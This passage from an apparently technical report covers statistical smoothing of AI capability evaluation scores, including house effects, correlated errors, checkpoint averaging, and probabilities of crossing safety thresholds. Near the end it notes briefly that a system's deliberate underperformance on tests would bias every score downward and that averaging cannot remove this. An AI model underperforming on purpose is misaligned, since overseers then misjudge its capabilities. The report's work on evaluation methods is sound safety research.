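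The anchored model estimated the bias of an internet poll at −5.7 percentage points and that of a mostly face-to-face poll at −4.9. Two of the three telephone pollsters had biases too small to distinguish from zero. The average bias across the five firms was −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to −1.2, although Jackman had assumed before the election that their biases averaged zero. A smoother that relied on that assumption would have produced a precise series at the wrong level, though it could still have tracked changes during the campaign.

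If two organisations test the same models, an analyst can estimate the difference between their house effects and join their series. The analyst cannot tell how much bias the organisations share, because AI evaluation has no equivalent of the election result against which polls can be checked. The analyst can either choose one organisation as the reference and describe every estimate as relative to its method, or give the shared bias a variance based on judgement and include it in every error band for the capability level.

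A house effect can also change. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (freerangestats.info, 2017) describes a model in which one pollster's bias takes a new value from the date it began to include an online sample. The same method suits an evaluator that changes its agent software on a known date. The size of the change is much easier to estimate if another organisation's scores, or scores for a set of old models, are available from both before and after it.

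### Errors that move with capability

So far we have assumed that the errors are unrelated to changes in capability. This assumption fails if evaluators change their methods because a new model has arrived. Their existing software may not suit a model that works in a new way, so the model's first score is too low just when capability has risen most. Or they may prepare more carefully for a model they expect to be a major advance, which makes its score too high.

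Let γ be the covariance between growth w_t and the error e_t in the score that follows it, and suppose that the errors are otherwise independent. The gain becomes

K = (P⁻ + γ) / (P⁻ + r + 2γ)

With q = 0.04 and r = 0.16, a correlation of 0.5 means γ = 0.04, and a correlation of −0.5 means γ = −0.04.

The scores alone cannot determine γ. Changes between neighbouring scores have variance q + 2r + 2γ, and consecutive changes have covariance −(r + γ). These two figures determine q and the sum r + γ, but not r and γ separately. An analyst who assumes that γ is zero will therefore estimate r + γ and mistake it for r:

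| γ | Gain, either way | Actual standard error | Standard error reported if the analyst assumes γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.04 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The capability estimates are the same under either assumption because the gain is the same, but the error bands are wrong. When growth and error tend to have the same sign, the error offsets the filter's lag behind a jump, so the estimate is more accurate than its error band indicates. When they tend to have opposite signs, the error adds to the lag, and the 95% interval covers the true capability only about 86% of the time.

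An analyst who has a value for γ from other data can use it in a standard filter. *Testing quantum mechanics* (2013) gives a short derivation that splits growth into a part predictable from the measurement error and an independent remainder. The predictable part is γ/r times the error, and the remainder has variance q − γ²/r. *Insights from Kalman Filtering with Correlated Noises Recursive Least-Square Algorithm* (2025) describes another method, which adds the growth noise to the state but takes more computation. Textbook formulas often pair a measurement error with the growth after the measurement rather than the growth before it. Bryson and Henrikson's appendix uses this pairing, so an analyst who copied its equations without shifting the dates would correct for the wrong relationship.

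Improvements to test software usually last, so they are harder to handle than an error at a single date. If every new model comes with better software that raises its score by another 0.10 logits, the estimated growth rate is 0.10 logits a quarter too high. The series looks just like one in which capability grows faster, so no choice of q, r, φ or γ would reveal the problem.

Cross-testing can reveal it. The evaluator runs the old and new models with both versions of the software:

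| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New model | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In this invented example, the published series would rise by 1.0 logit, from 0.5 to 1.5. The new model is 0.5 logits better than the old one with the old software and 0.7 better with the new software. The new software adds 0.3 logits to the old model's score and 0.5 to the new model's. Subtracting the old model's 0.3 from the total rise would leave 0.7 logits, of which 0.2 appear only when the new model uses the new software.

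Whether to count that improvement as capability depends on what the series measures. If θ describes the complete system a user would run, better software is real growth and the analyst should not remove it. If θ describes the model alone, the evaluator should keep the software version fixed and report results with newer software separately. A fixed version can put new models at a growing disadvantage if developers stop training them to work with that kind of software. Running the cross-test at each major release would show whether this disadvantage is growing.

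## What smoothing achieved in tests on real data

The gains from smoothing calculated so far assume that the analyst knows how capability changes and how the errors behave. Two studies show how smoothing performs on real data. The first fits a full state-space model to children's reading tests. The second uses simple averages of language-model checkpoints, but checks them against the later scores of larger models.

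### A state-space model of reading ability

Wang and colleagues studied a reading program from MetaMetrics, an educational measurement company. In each session, a pupil picked an article near their estimated level. The software blanked out some words, and the pupil chose each missing word from four options. Because the software created new questions for every pupil, Wang and colleagues couldn't use other pupils' answers to estimate how hard a question was. The model instead takes the average difficulty of an article's questions from a computer analysis of the article's vocabulary and syntax.

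The growth equation for one pupil is

θ_k = θ_(k−1) + c(1 − θ_(k−1)/L)Δ⁺ + w_k

where Δ⁺ = min(Δ, 14) and w_k has variance qΔ. Here θ_k is ability on the kth test day, in logits, Δ is the number of days since the previous test day, and c is the pupil's own growth rate. Growth slows as ability rises and would stop at L. MetaMetrics had estimated 1/L as 0.118 in earlier experiments, which puts L at about 8.5 logits. A pupil with c = 0.005 would gain 0.07 logits in a fortnight at an ability of 0, but only 0.045 at an ability of 3.

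The 14-day cap applies to expected growth but not to the variance. The equation is easier to compute than it looks. Subtracting L from both sides gives

θ_k − L = (1 − cΔ⁺/L)(θ_(k−1) − L) + w_k

which is linear in ability, so an ordinary Kalman filter can handle it once c and q have values.

The measurement equation gives the log-odds that the pupil answers question i about article j correctly:

logit(p) = θ_k − a_kj + b_k + h_kj + ε_kji

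The article's average difficulty is a_kj, and ε_kji is how much one question's difficulty differs from that average. The daily effect, b_k, is a session effect in the sense used earlier. It applies to every answer the pupil gives that day and could reflect illness or mood. The test effect, h_kj, applies to all answers about one article, since a pupil who misunderstands the article may get several questions wrong. The test effects for each day must sum to zero. Otherwise, raising all of them and lowering the daily effect by the same amount would leave every prediction unchanged.

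The equation does not account for guessing, although a pupil who picks words at random gets a quarter of them right. Wang and colleagues mention adding parameters as a possible extension.

Each pupil has their own variances for the daily and test effects, but all pupils share one process variance, q, because unpredictable growth can hardly be distinguished from daily effects in a single pupil's record, especially if the tests are equally spaced. If some pupils develop more erratically than others, the model smooths their results too much and those of steadier pupils too little.

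### Simulated and real pupils

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on the ten simulated pupils, whose true abilities they knew and whose test days were 11 to 40 days apart. The 95% intervals contained the true ability 98.3% of the time. Coverage was 100% for six pupils and 91% for the worst. The intervals were somewhat too wide overall, probably partly because the estimate of q was about twice the true value. For the growth rates and variances, the intervals contained 30 of the 31 true values.

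True ability both rose and fell for three of the four simulated pupils plotted in the paper. The model assumes that ability usually grows, so its estimates tended to keep rising when ability fell, and turned downwards only once the evidence was strong enough.

The simulation was a favourable test because Wang and colleagues generated the data from the same model they then fitted, and because the difficulty of every test was within 0.1 logits of the pupil's true ability, where answers are most informative. It shows that the computation works, but not that real pupils follow the model.

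The real-data analysis covered 25 of the program's 1,983 pupils, most of them in second grade. Each took between 60 and 304 tests, on 50 to 100 different days. The longest break was 45 days for one pupil and 219 days for another. The unpredictable part of one day's growth had an estimated standard deviation of 0.061 logits, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.076. That is almost three times the value in the simulation, so real abilities were much less steady than the simulated ones. Over 100 days, these unpredictable changes add up to a standard deviation of 0.61 logits.

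Ability generally rose over time, but for some pupils it appeared to drop after a long break. Wang and colleagues suggest that these pupils may have lost some ability because they read little during the holidays, or that they were out of practice with the software. In the second case, the drop would be a measurement error. The model has no term for an error that appears after a break and then wears off, so it would treat much of that error as a change in ability.

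The study also found strong evidence for both shared effects. The standard deviations of the daily and test effects were large for almost all the pupils, with 95% intervals well away from zero. These intervals cannot include negative values, so the evidence lies in their distance from zero. The prior did not favor larger standard deviations over very small ones, so the result came from the data. The effects were also similar in size from pupil to pupil.

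Ignoring the daily effects in the simulation would have made r much too small. Without shared effects, 40 answers in a day would measure a simulated pupil's ability with a variance of about 0.12. The daily effects had variances between 0.45 and 1.0, so they accounted for most of r, and asking more questions on the same day would have reduced it very little.

### Real-time estimates against the company's method

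Wang and colleagues also produced real-time estimates, using only the data available by each test day, and compared them with estimates from MetaMetrics's existing method, which relied heavily on a pupil's previous results. Since the pupils' true abilities were unknown, they measured both sets of estimates against the new model's own retrospective estimates, which were smoothed using the full record. The average mean squared error was 0.0851 for the new method and 0.1311 for the existing one, a reduction of 35%. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of 0.29 and 0.36 logits. The existing method was closer to the retrospective estimates for one of the four pupils whose results the paper plots.

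Judging the real-time estimates against the retrospective ones favours the new method, because both come from the same model and the retrospective estimates include all the data behind the real-time ones. On a pupil's last test day, the two are almost identical, even if both are far from the truth. The real-time runs also benefited from using the value of q from the full record, which would not have been available at the time.

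How much the yardstick matters depends on whether the model is right. If it is, the error that remains in a smoothed estimate is unrelated to anything in the data, so for any real-time method

true mean squared error = mean squared distance from the smoothed estimate + variance of the smoothed estimate

Both published figures would then be too low by the same amount. The difference of 0.046 between them would be correct, but the 35% reduction would be too large. If the smoothed variance were 0.05, for example, the errors would be 0.135 and 0.181, a reduction of 25%.

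The comparison is less trustworthy if the model is wrong. For example, a lack of practice with the software might show up in the model as a loss of reading ability. The real-time and retrospective estimates would share that error, so it would not make the new method look worse. The existing method could even look worse for being right. Comparing how well each method predicted the pupils' next answers would have been fairer.

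Wang and colleagues also report that the retrospective estimates rarely fell outside the real-time uncertainty bands. This is weak evidence that the bands were wide enough, because a smoothed estimate can fall outside the band much less often than the true capability does. In the earlier worked example (q = 0.04, r = 0.16), the smoothed estimate would fall outside the filter's 95% band less than 0.2% of the time, compared with 5% for the true capability.

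### Averaging checkpoints to choose training data

Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets to decide which one to use for a large model. Heineman and colleagues tested whether averaging checkpoints improves such decisions. They defined the noise of a benchmark as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last n checkpoints, divided by the mean score:

noise = √[Σ(m_i − m̄)² / (n − 1)] / m̄

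where m_i is the score of checkpoint i and m̄ is the mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare benchmarks that use different units. This measure is cheap because it needs only one training run. To see whether it reflects other kinds of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting weights and ten with different orders of training data. Benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tended to vary more between training runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

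The first test of averaging used models trained on 25 datasets, which form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether models with 60 million parameters ranked the two datasets in the same order as models with a billion parameters. They call the share of matching pairs decision accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%. They calculated it first from only the final checkpoints, then from the average of the last five.

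The second test used scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting a large model's performance from smaller ones. Heineman and colleagues fitted

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where the loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. An S-shaped curve then converts the loss into a benchmark score. They fitted both formulas to models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a model with 13 billion.

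Some of the results were:

| Test | Benchmark | Final checkpoint | Average of last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Mean of 30 tasks | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Decision accuracy | HellaSwag (common sense) | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| Decision accuracy | SocialIQA (social situations) | 79.9% | 79.0% |
| Prediction error | Mean of 30 tasks | 1.03 points | 0.86 points |
| Prediction error | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.46 points | 3.85 points |
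| Prediction error | HumanEval (programming) | 7.71 points | 8.85 points |
| Prediction error | GSM Symbolic P1 (a variant of GSM8K) | 27.15 points | 83.62 points |

The right-hand column averages the checkpoints of both the small and the large models for decision accuracy. For prediction error, it averages the small models' checkpoints, and the target is an average in both columns.

Averaging raised decision accuracy on the 30-task mean by about seven correct pairs out of 300. Heineman and colleagues write that averaging helped on "all but two tasks", but their detailed results show that accuracy improved on 12 of the 30 tasks, fell on 6 and did not change on 12. The unchanged tasks include all 11 in mathematics and programming, where the figures are identical to two decimal places whichever models the researchers averaged. This may mean that only the final checkpoints had scores on those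 tasks.

These decision accuracies use bits per byte, which is based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. With ordinary scores such as accuracy, averaging checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the 30-task mean from 62.2% to 77.3%, although it changed by no more than 2.3 points for any individual task. Such a large gain is surprising because averaging 30 tasks should already have removed much of their independent noise. Something else, such as missing results for some tasks, may have disturbed the mean at individual checkpoints.

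### Where averaging helped least

Averaging improved the scaling-law predictions on 20 of the 30 tasks. At least four of those improvements were only 0.01 points. If averaging made no difference and the tasks were independent, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing improvements on 20 or more. Several of the tasks are variants of one another, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if that 5% were accurate.

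Averaging made the prediction for GSM Symbolic P1 worse. The published errors imply that the large model's true score was about 15%, while the prediction was about 42% with the final checkpoints and 99% with the averages. The prediction depends on extrapolating an S-shaped curve from the scores of small models, which solve very few problems of this kind. Averaging makes those scores more precise, but they still contain little information about where the curve begins to rise.

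Averaging also can't remove an error that all the checkpoints share. The checkpoints of one run have the same starting weights and training data order, and they answer the same questions. Heineman and colleagues averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before measuring the differences between training runs, so averaging had not removed those differences. A developer who trains one model per dataset could still choose the worse dataset because its model had lucky starting weights. A second run with different starting weights would help more than further checkpoints from the first.

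An average also describes a training run's recent performance rather than that of its final checkpoint. That is appropriate for choosing a dataset, but deciding whether to release the final checkpoint requires knowing how that checkpoint performs.

Heineman and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they smoothed scores recorded during training. They used an exponential moving average, which is equivalent to a constant-gain Kalman filter for a random walk, to predict which partly trained models would be better at the end. At almost every point in training, the smoothed scores predicted the final ranking better than single-checkpoint scores did. The moving average's lag largely cancels when the two models being compared are improving at similar rates.

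Changing the measurement often helped more than averaging. When Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of the larger models, switching from each benchmark's usual score to bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, decision accuracy rose from 51% to 90%. Small models solve so few of these problems that their usual scores hardly differ, but they still differ in the probabilities they assign to the correct answers. However, bits per byte measures the probability a model assigns to a given answer, not whether it can solve the problem.

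Evaluators can also drop noisy benchmarks. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) followed ten benchmarks through the training of a small Hindi language model and dropped four whose scores were too noisy or too weakly related to training progress. This makes training curves easier to read, but the remaining benchmarks are weaker evidence that the model is improving, because they were selected partly for their rising scores. One of the paper's measures, the mean score divided by the standard deviation across checkpoints, also counts steady improvement as noise.

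### A simulated comparison with a moving average

*Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (Ahmad, 2026) compares a state-space model with a simpler smoother more directly. It tracks the technical capabilities of software organisations rather than AI systems, and almost all its data are synthetic. Each simulated organisation produces automatic records of its software delivery, with correlated errors, and completes a survey with a persistent bias every four weeks. The state-space model treats capability as a random walk, includes the survey bias in the state, and produces filtered rather than smoothed estimates.

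The state-space model's root mean squared error was 0.1261, compared with 0.1452 for an exponential moving average whose gain Ahmad had tuned on separate data. Most of this advantage came from the surveys, which the moving average did not use. Without them, the state-space model's error was 0.1410, only 3% lower than the moving average's.

In the simulation, the full model's 90% intervals contained the true capability 90.3% of the time. Coverage fell to 86.2% when the model wrongly treated correlated records as independent, and to 63.1% when it wrongly treated the surveys as unbiased. With the surveys treated as unbiased, the state-space model's error was 0.2179, considerably higher than the moving average's.

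In Ahmad's simulation, better estimates of capability barely improved forecasts of incidents such as software failures. Ahmad measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The full model scored 0.2003, the moving average 0.2005, and the unsmoothed records 0.2060, even though the unsmoothed records had an estimation error of 0.3283. The simulated incidents are largely random even when capability is known exactly, which limits how much any smoother could improve the forecasts. A separate part of the study used real software records but did not test the state-space model.

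### Held-out tests on AI evaluation scores

A single search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that fits a state-space model to AI evaluation scores and tests it on results held out of the fit, but the search could easily have missed one. Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves has a similar purpose, but it extrapolates capability estimates that were calculated separately.

Researchers have tested other methods on held-out scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods on past results from 38 language models. Some of the methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or computing power, while others first predict a general measure of capability and convert it into a benchmark score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) combines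 a model of underlying capabilities with scaling laws. The combined method predicts scores on new data better than earlier methods based on scaling laws.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. It used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the high end of the scores that models reach with a given amount of training computation. The curves were fitted to earlier generations of models and tested on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended share. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score for a given amount of computation kept rising, so a curve fitted to earlier models became outdated. A state-space model could let the curve move over time, and a fair test would compare its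 predictions for later models with those of the fixed curve.

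## Checking the model and using the estimate in a decision

A state-space model that works well on reading tests or training checkpoints may not suit another series. The analyst has to check it on that series before anyone relies on its estimates.

### Prediction errors

A standardised prediction error is the gap between a score and the filter's prediction, divided by the gap's standard deviation, √S. If the model is right, these errors average zero, their squares average one, and neighbouring errors are uncorrelated.

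| Pattern in the errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Mostly positive | Expected growth μ too low |
| Squares average well above 1 | q or r too small |
| Squares average well below 1 | q or r too large, or measurement error that persists |
| Neighbouring errors tend to agree in sign | Gain too low, or measurement error that persists |
| Neighbouring errors tend to alternate in sign | Gain too high |

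The four quarterly scores give three errors, 1.00, −0.81 and 0.69, whose squares average 0.71. This average is weak evidence about whether the model is correct, because a correct model would produce an average between 0.07 and 3.1 in 95% of series this short. Even with sixteen scores, the range is 0.42 to 1.83.

*A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) warns against using the distances between the scores and the smoothed estimates to check the model, because each smoothed estimate already uses the score it is compared with. The distances are also correlated with each other even when the model is right.

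Discarding outliers also distorts the check, as *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) explains. If an analyst drops every score more than two standard deviations from its prediction, the remaining squared standardized errors average 0.77 for a correct filter and 0.93 for a filter whose prediction variances should be 50% larger. The faulty filter looks better because its average is closer to the expected value of 1.

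*The kinematics of global warming* (2026) reports standardised errors with means near zero and standard deviations near one for five temperature records, and concludes that its filter is well calibrated. These results are weaker evidence when the variances q and r are estimated from the same data as the errors. If q and r can be scaled together freely, maximum likelihood sets the scale so that the squared standardised errors average one. Their size is a more demanding test when r comes from a separate error inventory.

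Persistent measurement error can make a filter's intervals look too wide when they are too narrow. In the earlier example with φ = 0.8, the ordinary filter's 95% intervals covered the true capability only 82% of the time. Its squared prediction errors would average 0.54, because the estimate already includes part of the error that returns in the next score. An analyst who checked only this average might narrow the intervals further. The correlation of 0.52 between neighbouring prediction errors would be a better warning sign, but refitting q and r to the same scores would remove most of it and reduce coverage to about 30%. Prediction errors measure how well a model predicts scores, and those scores include the persistent error.

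Estimates can remain accurate even when prediction errors are correlated. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) reports a negligible loss of accuracy from such errors, but recommends treating the filter's stated uncertainty for the affected quantity as approximate.

### Coverage on simulated data

To check the coverage of the intervals, the analyst can simulate series with known capability and the same dates and numbers of tasks as the real series. The whole procedure, including the estimation of q, should be repeated on each simulated series, because a filter given the true q will perform better than one that uses an estimate. With 1,000 series, the estimated coverage of a 95% interval has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

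Simulating only from the fitted model has the same limit as the test on simulated pupils, so the analyst should also simulate jumps, persistent errors and changes of test, and report coverage separately for each date. Suppose capability jumps by one logit beyond expected growth shortly before the seventeenth of twenty tests, with q = 0.04 and r = 0.16. The filter's 95% intervals then cover the truth 32% of the time at the seventeenth test, 68% at the eighteenth and 85% at the nineteenth, but average coverage over all twenty dates is about 90%.

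### Forecasts of later evaluations

A stricter check is to forecast each later score with parameters estimated only from the scores before it, as Epoch AI did when it compared growth curves. A check based on ordinary prediction errors is easier to pass because the parameters are usually estimated from the full series, including the scores being predicted.

The forecast interval has to account for the error in the new test score. For the fifth quarter of the worked example, the forecast is 1.19 + 0.30 = 1.49 logits, with a variance of 0.066 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.27. The 95% interval is 0.48 to 2.50 logits, or 62% to 92% of tasks solved. One score inside such a wide interval is weak support for the model. The model's forecast errors should also be smaller than those of a simple rule, such as adding the usual growth to the last score.

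Results depend on which period the analyst hides. Ho and colleagues chose September 2024 as their cutoff because reasoning models were about to appear, and found that extending the trend from there would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Hiding only a period without such a change would not have revealed this underestimate.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives an example of a stricter forecasting test. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds and forecast when each would learn to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Each forecast started from the point when an internal mechanism that usually precedes this ability had formed. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 90%, calibrated on 15 of the models, contained the actual time for all of the other 15. Intervals with a true coverage of only 82% would also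 do this 5% of the time. Howe then tested the rule, without changing it, on two new set-ups, where the intervals contained the actual time for 10 out of 10 models and 9 out of 10.

Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability. In one artificial language, the original signal gave a false alarm for all 10 of these models, but there were no false alarms when a second signal was also required. Testing only models that acquired the ability would not have revealed this weakness.

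### Refits and revisions

The analyst should rerun the filter with other plausible settings. For the four-score series, the results for the latest quarter are:

| Setting changed | Estimate | Standard error | Probability above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (μ = 0.30, q = 0.04, r = 0.16, φ = 0) | 1.19 | 0.26 | 11% |
| q = 0 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 4% |
| q = 0.16 | 1.24 | 0.31 | 21% |
| r = 0.04 | 1.24 | 0.16 | 5% |
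| φ = 0.8 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 26% |
| μ = 0 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 1% |
| μ = 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.26 | 28% |

The estimates for different values of q, r and φ differ by only 0.11 logits, but the probability that capability is above 1.5 ranges from 4% to 26%. Expected growth, μ, affects this probability even more. Four scores provide little information about μ, so the analyst needs to justify its value from other evidence or average over several values.

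The analyst should save every published estimate and compare it with later revisions. If the model is right, the variance of the revision from a filtered to a fully smoothed estimate equals the filtered variance minus the smoothed variance. In a long series with q = 0.04 and r = 0.16, this gives a typical revision of √(0.062 − 0.039), or 0.15 logits. Much larger revisions mean that the published intervals were too narrow, and revisions that are mostly upward mean that the filter has been lagging behind growth. The revisions are calculated from the prediction errors, so they are not independent evidence, but they show decision-makers how far an estimate they relied on has moved. Changes to the scale or the test can also alter old estimates, and the analyst should record those revisions separately.

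### The probability of having crossed a threshold

Developers often promise extra safeguards once a system reaches a stated capability. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 logits, a success rate of 82%. With normal errors, the probability that capability is above a threshold c is

P(θ > c) = 1 − Φ((c − m)/s)

where m is the estimate, s is its standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the worked example, (1.5 − 1.19)/0.26 is about 1.2, which gives 11%. The answer changes with the evidence and the error model:

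| Basis | Estimate | Standard error | Probability above 1.5 | Act if a missed crossing costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered estimate | 1.19 | 0.26 | 11% | 8 false alarms |
| Same estimate, allowing for persistent error | 1.19 | 0.37 | 20% | 4 false alarms |
| Last score alone | 1.4 | 0.40 | 40% | 1.5 false alarms |

The last score alone gives the highest probability because it is only 0.1 logits below the threshold and has the largest standard error. The filter gives a lower estimate because the earlier scores suggest that the fourth was high partly by chance. Its smaller standard error also makes a value above 1.5 less likely. If the measurement error persists from quarter to quarter, the earlier scores contain less independent information than the filter assumes, and the probability rises to 20%. When the error band is too narrow, the probability of being above the threshold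 comes out too low if the estimate is below the threshold and too high if it is above.

The last column comes from a rule for weighing the two mistakes. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives it for approving a production process. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crossing, the evaluator should act when the probability of a crossing exceeds

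F / (F + M)

If missing a crossing is five times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 17%, so the evaluator should act on a 20% probability of a crossing but not on an 11% one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) notes that missing a dangerous capability can lead to a harmful release, while an evaluation that is too strict can restrict useful systems and erode trust in later warnings. It recommends agreeing on the threshold before testing, when nobody knows whether the result will fall above or below it.

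The harm from crossing a capability threshold also depends on factors outside the test, so the chance of harm can differ from an 11% chance of crossing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises capability thresholds for often neglecting external factors such as who might misuse a system.

A third option is to collect more evidence. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives a rule for deciding whether to release a software change, reject it or test it in an experiment with real users. In an illustration with 183 past changes, mostly to headlines and images on a news site, the evaluation predicted the real outcomes so weakly that the rule required an experiment for every change. Schultzberg also warns that a team which stops running experiments on the changes it approves can no longer tell whether its evaluation still works for those changes.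 Random audits of approved changes restore that information. A capability evaluator could likewise run more thorough tests on a random sample of the systems well below the threshold.

A decision that must hold until the next evaluation needs a forecast. One quarter ahead, expected capability is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.33, so the probability of being above 1.5 rises from 11% to 49%. A developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) deals with this by setting lower "alert thresholds", which should flag a system that might reach a critical level before its next assessment. In a long series with the example's settings, keeping that chance below 5% would require an alert at 0.67 logits:

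1.5 − 0.30 − 1.645 × 0.32 = 0.67

This is a success rate of 66%, compared with 82% at the threshold itself.

### The delay after a sudden jump

Suppose capability jumps from 0.8 to 1.8 logits, and ignore ordinary growth. With the long-run gain of 0.39, the filter on average gives:

| Evaluations since the jump | Share of jump still missing | Estimate | Probability above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1.19 | 11% |
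| 2 | 37% | 1.43 | 39% |
| 3 | 23% | 1.57 | 62% |

The first row has the same estimate and probability as the worked example. An estimate of 1.19 might reflect steady growth or be the first sign of a jump to 1.8. With quarterly tests, the estimate passes the threshold six months after the first test that could have detected the jump. With monthly tests of the same precision, the estimate would still miss 42% of the jump after three months, compared with 61% after a single quarterly test.

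*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes the same developer for testing more often only after someone notices rapid progress, because by then the jump may be larger than the developer's safeguards can handle.

A jump-tolerant growth model reduces the delay substantially only when a jump is large compared with the noise. Suppose each quarter has a 5% chance of an extra change with a standard deviation of one logit. A score one logit above its prediction then raises the probability of a jump only to 10%, and the estimate moves 44% of the way to the score instead of 39%. If the score is two logits above its prediction, the probability of a jump is 91% and the estimate moves 83% of the way. A faulty test that produced the same score would move the estimate just as far.

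The evaluator can also set a separate trigger on the raw results, such as any score above 1.5. If capability is 1.8 and a score has a standard error of 0.40, the trigger goes off at the first test 77% of the time, while the filtered estimate exceeds 1.5 only about 11% of the time. But a system that stays at 1.0 has an 11% chance of setting off the trigger at each test, or 36% over a year of quarterly tests. The trigger is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to conclude that the system has crossed the threshold.

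Detecting faster growth involves the same trade-off. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months under moderate noise. It also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. Increasing the noise from half to four times its baseline made detection take about four times as long. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

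Retesting at once is the most direct way to check a surprising score, but the analyst should not simply feed the new results into the old filter, because it assumes that almost all the information from earlier quarters still applies. After three sessions on the same date, the filter's estimate would be 1.46, still missing 34% of the jump. The average of the three sessions alone would be about 1.8, with a standard error of 0.23 if their errors were independent. That gives a 90% chance that the true value is above the threshold.

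A raw trigger followed by an immediate retest therefore works better than changing the growth model alone. The evaluator can compare the retest score on its own with the threshold, then increase q for that quarter if the jump is real. Leaving out the score that set off the trigger avoids counting its chance error twice. The evaluator should also retest surprisingly low scores, since retesting only the high ones would bias the series downwards.

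### A theoretical model of detection delays

Delays can also arise because the evaluator has too few suitable tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, analyse this in a theoretical model. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale and estimate a system's level as the highest one that any test has detected. If x is the actual level, the probability that this estimate is no higher than z is

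exp(−∫ k(u) du), integrated from z to x

where k(u) is the rate at which tests detect capabilities around level u. With a constant rate, the estimate is eventually too low by 1/k on average. The chance that the tests have not yet detected a crossing of threshold c is e^(−k(x − c)).

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 5. Danger rises by one level per time step, and the high detection rate is four times the low one:

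| Detection rate | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | Almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Low throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| High up to level 6, then very low | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Low up to level 6, then very low | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it leaves out the 40% of crossings that the tests never detect. If the threshold lies beyond the level where testing becomes sparse, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their effort between tests near the current frontier and harder tests. Concentrating on the frontier lets the underestimate grow, while testing only around a distant threshold gives little warning that systems are approaching it.

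In the model, when the detection rate falls from 2 to 0.1, which fits the third row, the expected estimate at first grows only a twentieth as fast as actual danger. After smoothing, this would look like a slowdown in capability growth, and the smoother's lag would delay detection further.

These results are theoretical and use invented detection rates. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never give false positives and that different dangers fit on one scale. They considered applying the model to published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, but found it hard to infer detection rates from the results. In *CENTRY*, a later theoretical paper, Banerjee and Raju (2026) track hidden risks from a deployed system's data, hardware and model, and derive guarantees on detection delay and false alarms that also depend on stated assumptions.

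### Biases that averaging preserves

Weak elicitation, contamination and deliberate underperformance can each shift every score in the same direction. Averaging does not remove this shift, so more scores only narrow the error band around the wrong value.

Elicitation is the effort to get a system to show what it can do, through prompts, tools and enough attempts. If better elicitation would raise every score in the worked example by 0.5 logits, the estimate would be 1.69 instead of 1.19, and the probability that the capability is above 1.5 would be 77% instead of 11%. If the evaluator thinks this shortfall is about 0.5 but could easily be 0.3 higher or lower, the standard error becomes 0.39 and the probability becomes 68%. The shortfall can be measured only by running experiments with stronger elicitation.

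Contamination usually raises scores. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a system must find a security flaw in a program. If the flaw was in the training data, the system may reproduce a known solution from memory, and every rerun will overstate its ability in the same way. Allowing internet access creates a similar problem, but removing it makes the test less like a real attack. Using new, unpublished tasks helps more than adding runs.

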